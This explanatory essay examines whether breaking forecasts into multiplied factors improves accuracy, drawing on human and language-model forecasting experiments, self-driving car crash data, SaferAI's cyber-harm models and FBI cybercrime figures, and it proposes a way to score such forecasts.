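Questions in forecasting tournaments are mostly about whether an event will happen, so a forecaster who splits one into factors has to multiply probabilities, as Carlsmith did for AI catastrophe. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looked for tests of whether this improves accuracy and found only weak evidence for or against it. Most of the research it cites is about other kinds of splitting, such as separating a sales trend from its seasonal pattern. According to a review quoted in the post, splitting can reduce accuracy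 if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if answering so many questions tires people. The post also suggests that four forecasters could run an experiment of 70 forecasts in less than six hours.

Organisers also split questions for reasons other than accuracy. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes breaking broad policy issues into specific questions, partly because some readers want details and others want the overall picture.

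Averaging over cases has better support than multiplying a chain. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions. They could think of a related event, estimate how likely it was, and estimate the probability of the answer both with and without it. If the event is 30 per cent likely, and the answer is 80 per cent likely with it and 10 per cent likely without it, the result is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31 per cent. Estimates made this way were more accurate than direct ones and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. Unlike multiplying a chain of required steps, this calculation includes the cases where the first event doesn't happen, so it can't leave out alternative routes.

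### Language models that split questions

Language models can answer the same questions with and without splitting them into factors, so large comparisons are easy to run. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models 100 yes-or-no questions about events in December 2024, months after the models' training data ended. They compared a plain prompt with 37 others and scored the answers with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25.

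The models' average scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227. Asking them to break the event into parts worsened the score by 0.007, and asking for a rough calculation from parts worsened it by 0.008, but both differences could be due to chance. A prompt that encouraged Bayesian reasoning, in which the forecaster starts with a probability and updates it on each piece of evidence, worsened the score by 0.030, which was statistically significant. It also moved the forecasts further from 50 per cent. A second study, which added OpenAI's early reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, found no prompt that reliably helped.

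These models' scores were not far below 0.25, which suggests they had little information about the events, and they may have had no more about the parts than about the whole. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used newer models that could search the web. Their system wrote 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025, on subjects such as regulation, court cases and diplomacy. On a subset of these, breaking questions into subquestions improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. For comparison, switching from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro improved it from 0.149 to 0.134 on the questions used to compare models.

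Splitting may not have caused that gain. Bosse and colleagues describe the subquestions as a way to put in more research effort, and a model that did the same amount of extra research on the original question might have improved just as much. The gain also doesn't show that multiplying the answers to subquestions works, because subquestions can improve a forecast just by turning up useful facts.

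Two later systems use the arithmetic in different ways. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes one that starts with the odds of an event and multiplies them by a number for each piece of evidence:

final odds = starting odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Each LR, or likelihood ratio, is the chance of seeing a piece of evidence if the event will happen, divided by the chance of seeing it if the event won't. The formula assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. An event with a starting probability of 20 per cent has odds of 0.25. Two reports with likelihood ratios of 3 each raise the odds to 2.25, or a probability of 69 per cent. But if the second report only repeats the first, the correct probability is 43 per cent. The system records every number, so a reviewer could find this mistake.

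*AlphaBet* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It instructs its forecasting agent to chain conditional probabilities carefully, but to treat the result as one more piece of evidence, "only as good as the assumptions behind it". The agent can therefore give a forecast that differs from the product of those probabilities if other evidence supports a different figure.

### Applying the results to AI-enabled harm

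The total harm from AI-enabled attacks is very uncertain, so it easily meets the first condition for splitting. Whether the parts are better known depends on the harm. For ransomware, surveys provide some evidence on recovery costs, but the number of attempts is mostly guesswork. Righetti's model of biological attacks resembles the question about Argentine immigrants because it multiplies a fairly well-known number of people by the tiny, poorly known share who try each year. People in the experiment greatly overestimated the answer to a question of this form, but unlike Righetti, they were guessing without any research.

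The gains on large numbers may not carry over to specialists either. Much of the improvement came from correcting people's reluctance to give huge answers, which someone who works with cybercrime losses every day may not share.

Without a known answer, forecasters can't measure whether direct or split estimates are more accurate. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest using the direct estimates if they are closer together than the split ones. Researchers could apply this rule to AI-enabled harm by asking half of a group of experts for the total and the other half for the factors. But the rule would have failed on the question where splitting helped most, which was about car accidents. The middle half of the direct estimates ranged over a factor of 15, compared with 52 for the split estimates, but nearly all of the direct estimates were far too low. Experts on AI could also agree on a wrong total.

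The evidence is weakest for rare catastrophes. MacGregor and Armstrong say that very small numbers, such as the yearly risk of dying from botulism, might be as hard to grasp as very large ones, but none of their ten problems had a tiny answer. The language models' questions don't test this either, because Bosse and colleagues' questions were about events within a few months, and 29 per cent of those events happened.

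The results on accident trends are the most similar to forecasts of harm from ordinary use of AI, because they concern future harm and use the same two factors. But Collopy and Yokum's shortest series covered 16 years, while chatbots have been in wide use for only about four. Also, nobody outside the AI companies has yearly figures for both the number of relevant conversations and the harm per conversation.

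## Have factor models of AI-enabled harm been tested against what happened?

Factor models of AI-enabled harm have hardly been tested against what happened. Murray and colleagues say that models like theirs are hard to validate because too little data links real harm to AI. The closest thing to a test involves self-driving cars, because California collects both figures that are missing for chatbots. Companies that test self-driving cars on the state's public roads must report each collision within ten days and their total mileage every year.

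### The self-driving car comparison

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared those collision reports with the self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database, which are mostly drawn from press reports. The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74 months. All its percentages use 85 months as the denominator.

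The database recorded at most four incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, so each count accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in the other. Because press reports can lag behind events, the paper also shifted one series by up to six months in each direction. The highest correlation, 0.199 at a lag of two months, was still not statistically significant.

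The correlation would be well below 1 even if the press covered a constant share of crashes. If crashes averaged nine a month with a standard deviation of five, and a random 8 per cent of them reached the database, the expected correlation would be only about 0.44, because the database's monthly counts would be small and noisy. The database also seems to include crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, which the state's reports on self-driving tests wouldn't cover.

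The paper then sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to how high the count was for that series and whether it was rising. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with the 9.7 per cent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.062.

The sources could not have agreed in every month, however, because the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months. Those months fell in a phase called "no evidenced occurrence", which California's series never entered because it had at least one collision every month. In the other 39 months the sources agreed 13 times, or 33 per cent, against roughly 21 per cent expected by chance. This agreement is slightly better than the overall figure, but still poor.

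A search for sudden changes in the average found three in the database and five in California's reports. Two of the dates, February 2021 and November 2024, appeared in both. This overlap means little, because every date found is a multiple of five months after January 2019, so the algorithm apparently considered only every fifth month. That leaves 14 possible dates. If three were picked at random for the database and five for California's reports, the two sets would share at least two dates about a quarter of the time.

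These comparisons test the incident record and the method of classifying it more than they test a product of factors. They compare counts with other counts and don't use mileage. The results suggest that press coverage varies too much for the database to track crashes from month to month.

The paper uses mileage only in a separate calculation for December 2020 to November 2024. Over that period, the number of incidents was flat, while incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.065 a month to a rise of about 0.019. Because the counts weren't growing and the fall in the rate could be chance, the calculation gives little support to the paper's conclusion that wider use, not growing danger, drives the incident counts.

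According to the paper's conference abstract, experts who read the same database can find turning points that the statistics miss. The researchers picked out June 2022, when the company Cruise expanded in California, and October 2023, when it withdrew after a crash. The nearest breaks in the state's data are six months and two months earlier. The researchers already knew the industry's history and had analysed the state's reports, so the test wasn't blind. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so their reading was unlikely to reveal a rising crash rate.

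Testing the product means predicting crashes from miles driven and crashes per mile. The national figures that Mengesha and colleagues used allow a rough test. From 2024 to 2025, crash reports rose 1.9-fold, to 1,021, while estimated mileage rose 3.3-fold. A forecaster who knew the 2025 mileage in advance but assumed the 2024 crash rate would have predicted about 1,760 crashes, 1.7 times the actual number. A forecast of no change in crashes would have been too low by a factor of 1.9. Knowing the mileage would barely have improved the forecast, because the crash rate fell so much.

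### Checks on SaferAI's estimates

SaferAI has checked its cyber models in other ways. In the review where a cybersecurity specialist objected to all three falsified probabilities out of 12, these were the changes:

| Stage of the attack | Original | Falsified | Specialist's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious software | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; maybe 60% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 90% | A little high |
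| Collecting data | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle |

The specialist knew that some values might be false. Murray and colleagues don't report what he said about the nine genuine estimates, so we can't tell whether he called most of those a little high too.

Even a perfect score here would not be evidence that the model forecasts well, because the specialist compared the estimates with his own beliefs. If most specialists share a mistaken belief, a wrong estimate will look right to them. The three changes also partly cancel out. Together they would cut the baseline for ransomware against small firms from $102 million a year to about $62 million, a small error for a model this uncertain.

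SaferAI has also made one comparison with a recorded total. In Murray and colleagues' baseline, a ten-person ransomware gang collects about 2.1 million dollars a year in ransoms, or 210,000 per member. They estimate that roughly 3,000 people rent ransomware. If each of them earned as much, ransoms would total about 600 million dollars a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put the worldwide total for 2024 at 813 million dollars.

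The two figures are fairly close, but the check is lenient. The low and high estimates of attempts per gang would give totals of 225 million and 1.5 billion, so many different inputs would have seemed consistent with 813 million. Chainalysis was also one of the sources for the share of victims who pay. The check leaves out recovery costs, which make up four-fifths of the modelled damage. It also covers only the baseline, so it can't test what the experts said about AI.

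### Cybercrime since late 2025

SaferAI's models estimated more harm than the baseline in seven of nine scenarios, given the AI available in October 2025. In 2025, the latest full year covered by FBI figures, Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to cybercrime, 26 per cent more than in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Complaints rose from about 860,000 to just over a million. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the increase in losses came from the greater number of complaints and the rest from larger losses per complaint.

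The direction fits the models, but most of 2025 had passed before October. For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that mention AI, and found more than 22,000, with losses of $893 million. Even if AI caused all of those losses and there were none like them in 2024, the remaining losses rose by 20 per cent.

The true AI share may be much larger. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI warned its count could be too low. Victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI. Wider awareness of deepfakes could also raise next year's count even if crime doesn't change.

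The models' largest uplift was for amateurs who trick firms into redirecting invoice payments. The FBI's closest category is business email compromise, in which criminals pose as executives or suppliers. It cost victims more than $3 billion in 2025, according to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026), and the FBI linked only about $30 million of that to AI. Few victims may have noticed the AI, or the predicted rise may not have happened yet, and one year's figures can't show which.

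The ransomware data are even weaker. Losses reported to the FBI came to just over $32 million in 2025, a small fraction of the ransoms Chainalysis counted worldwide in 2024. The FBI total could double if a few large victims decided to report their losses. It also can't show whether harm rose for small firms and fell for large ones, as the models imply.

An increase in reporting could account for the whole rise in reported cybercrime losses. The headline of TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) puts the true cost of online fraud at about seven times the losses reported to the FBI. If real losses were $150 billion in both years, a rise in the share reported from 11 to 14 per cent would produce the same trend.

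Crime figures also vary widely from year to year for reasons that may have nothing to do with AI. CU Times reports that complaints about data breaches fell by 14 per cent in 2024 and then rose by about a quarter, while complaints about credit card and cheque fraud fell by 6 per cent and then rose by 46 per cent. Surveys that Murray and colleagues cite put the average cost of recovering from ransomware at 1.82 million dollars in 2023, about 2.8 million in 2024 and 1.53 million in 2025. The simulated experts expected the AI of October 2025 to raise the most likely recovery cost for a small firm by 8 per cent, an increase too small to detect among changes of that size.

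Losses below the forecast wouldn't refute the factor models either, because good safeguards or better backups, which the models leave out, could explain the difference. Murray and colleagues add that AI systems improve so quickly that it is hard to attribute a change in attacks to any one level of capability. They advise anyone attempting this to record the best open and closed AI models available at each date.

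AI developers see some attempts that victims never report. Murray and colleagues cite a Google DeepMind analysis of more than 12,000 cases of AI use in cyberattacks, and Anthropic's November 2025 report on what it called the first reported AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. That campaign is some evidence against the simulated experts' view that AI would mostly hinder top state hackers, but it doesn't show that AI increased the harm from espionage. Developers' counts could eventually help estimate the number of attempts, but they also rise when detection improves, and a developer that looks only at its own models will miss criminals who switch to another company's.

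SaferAI has made one prediction that it expects cyber threat analysts to be able to check: once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware gang should attack substantially more often. In the published estimates from the simulated experts, the most likely value rises only from 200 attempts a year to 250, an increase about the size of an ordinary yearly swing in the FBI's figures.

Even perfect data on total harm would be a weak test of the models, because their ranges are so wide. For ransomware against small firms, the 90 per cent range is $9 million to $1.75 billion with the AI of October 2025, and $30 million to $2.9 billion with AI that solves nearly all the benchmark tasks. If both forecasts are lognormal and the true figure is $300 million, near the median of the second, that outcome is only about 1.3 times as likely under the second forecast as under the first.

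### Forecasts from counts alone

A product of factors is worth using only if it forecasts more accurately than a simpler method. For recorded incidents, the obvious simpler method is to extend the trend in yearly totals. This doesn't require estimating exposure, harm rate or reporting propensity, because the totals already reflect their combined effect.

One publicly available model does this for the AI Incident Database with a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, and gives recent years more weight. Its developers forecast each year from 2022 to 2024 using only earlier years:

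| Year | Forecast | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 |

The model's average error was 10.6 per cent, compared with 14.3 per cent for a simpler rule that scaled up the average of the previous three years by recent growth. The simpler rule came closer in 2023. All three actual totals fell within the model's 90 per cent ranges, but its developers had adjusted the width of those ranges using the same three years.

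For 2025 the model forecast 302 incidents, and Stanford HAI later reported 362. Repeating the growth from 2023 to 2024 would have given 310, which is slightly closer. The model forecasts 438 incidents for 2026 and about 1,900 for 2030, growth of roughly 45 per cent a year.

The recorded totals change because incidents can reach the database long after they happen. The self-driving car incidents took an average of 170 days to reach it. The model's data had 215 incidents for 2024, but Stanford HAI's later count was 233. McGregor (2026) writes in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that estimating the current number of incidents before all the reports are in is possible "but also super hard".

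Extrapolating from past incident counts works badly when the trend is about to turn. The three deepfake forecasts mentioned earlier ranged from 2.6 to 16.4 incidents a month, and a forecaster with only the counts had little reason to prefer one. Good separate data on use and on harm per use might have provided a reason, so a factor model should have an advantage in such cases.

Forecasts based on incident counts also predict how many incidents will be recorded rather than how much harm will occur, so a fair comparison has to use both methods to predict the same quantity. To predict database entries, the factor model would need to include the likelihood that harm is reported, as well as exposure and harm rate.

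### A test that forecasters could run now

Forecasters would first choose outcomes that someone will measure by a stable method and publish on a known date. Before the period begins, they would register a forecast, with a 90 per cent range, for each factor and for the total. Each factor also needs its own record. Such records exist for miles and crashes per mile, and for fraud complaints and losses per complaint. There is none for the number of ransomware gangs, so an error in that factor could go undetected indefinitely.

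Forecasters should also state how capable they assume AI will be. They could give one figure for the case where AI stays at its present level and another for the case where it passes a particular test, and reviewers would score the figure for whichever case came true. Otherwise, forecasters can blame almost any miss on AI improving faster or slower than expected.

The simplest way to measure the error in a single forecast figure is to take the logarithm of the forecast divided by the outcome. When factors multiply to give a total, their errors add up to the error in the total. Suppose a forecaster predicts the number of self-driving car crashes in the United States in 2026. The outcomes below are invented, and the direct extrapolation repeats the growth from 2024 to 2025.

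| | Forecast | Outcome | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles (millions) | 300 | 400 | −0.29 |
| Crashes per million miles | 5 | 4 | +0.22 |
| Crashes, from the two factors | 1,500 | 1,600 | −0.06 |
| Crashes, by direct extrapolation | 1,941 | 1,600 | +0.19 |

The factor forecast is more accurate on the total, but only because two larger errors in its factors cancelled, as happened in the emissions forecasts for 2015 to 2024. Without scores for the factors, a reviewer would give the forecast too much credit.

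Ranges need a score that rewards narrowness as well as accuracy, since a wide enough range always contains the outcome. A standard one for 90 per cent ranges, applied here on a logarithmic scale, is:

score = ln(high ÷ low) + 20 × distance outside the range

A lower score is better, and the distance is zero if the outcome falls inside the range. SaferAI's range of $9 million to $1.75 billion scores 5.3 if it contains the outcome. A rival forecast with a central estimate and a range extending a factor of three either way scores 2.2 if it contains the outcome. The rival would score worse than SaferAI only if the outcome fell more than about 17 per cent beyond the edge of the rival's range.

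One year's result for one harm would mostly reflect luck. If SaferAI tested all nine of its scenarios against a direct extrapolation, and the two methods were equally good, SaferAI would win at least eight comparisons about 2 per cent of the time and at least seven about 9 per cent of the time. It would therefore need at least eight wins to make a convincing case, and still more evidence if the scenarios tend to rise and fall together, as they probably do.

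Statistical models can also be backtested on past years if the forecaster uses only the data available at the time. People and language models are harder to test this way because they may already know what happened. Simulated experts can be tested fairly only on events after their training data end, and human experts only on events that haven't happened yet.

Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions for trials that measure how much AI helps people with cyberattack tasks, which they expect to be the least noisy check available. Such trials could show within months whether experts can predict AI's effect on the chance of success, but not its effect on the number of attackers or the damage. Forecasts of totals will take longer to check. The FBI published its 2025 figures in April 2026, so forecasts for 2027 registered this month could probably be scored in spring 2028.
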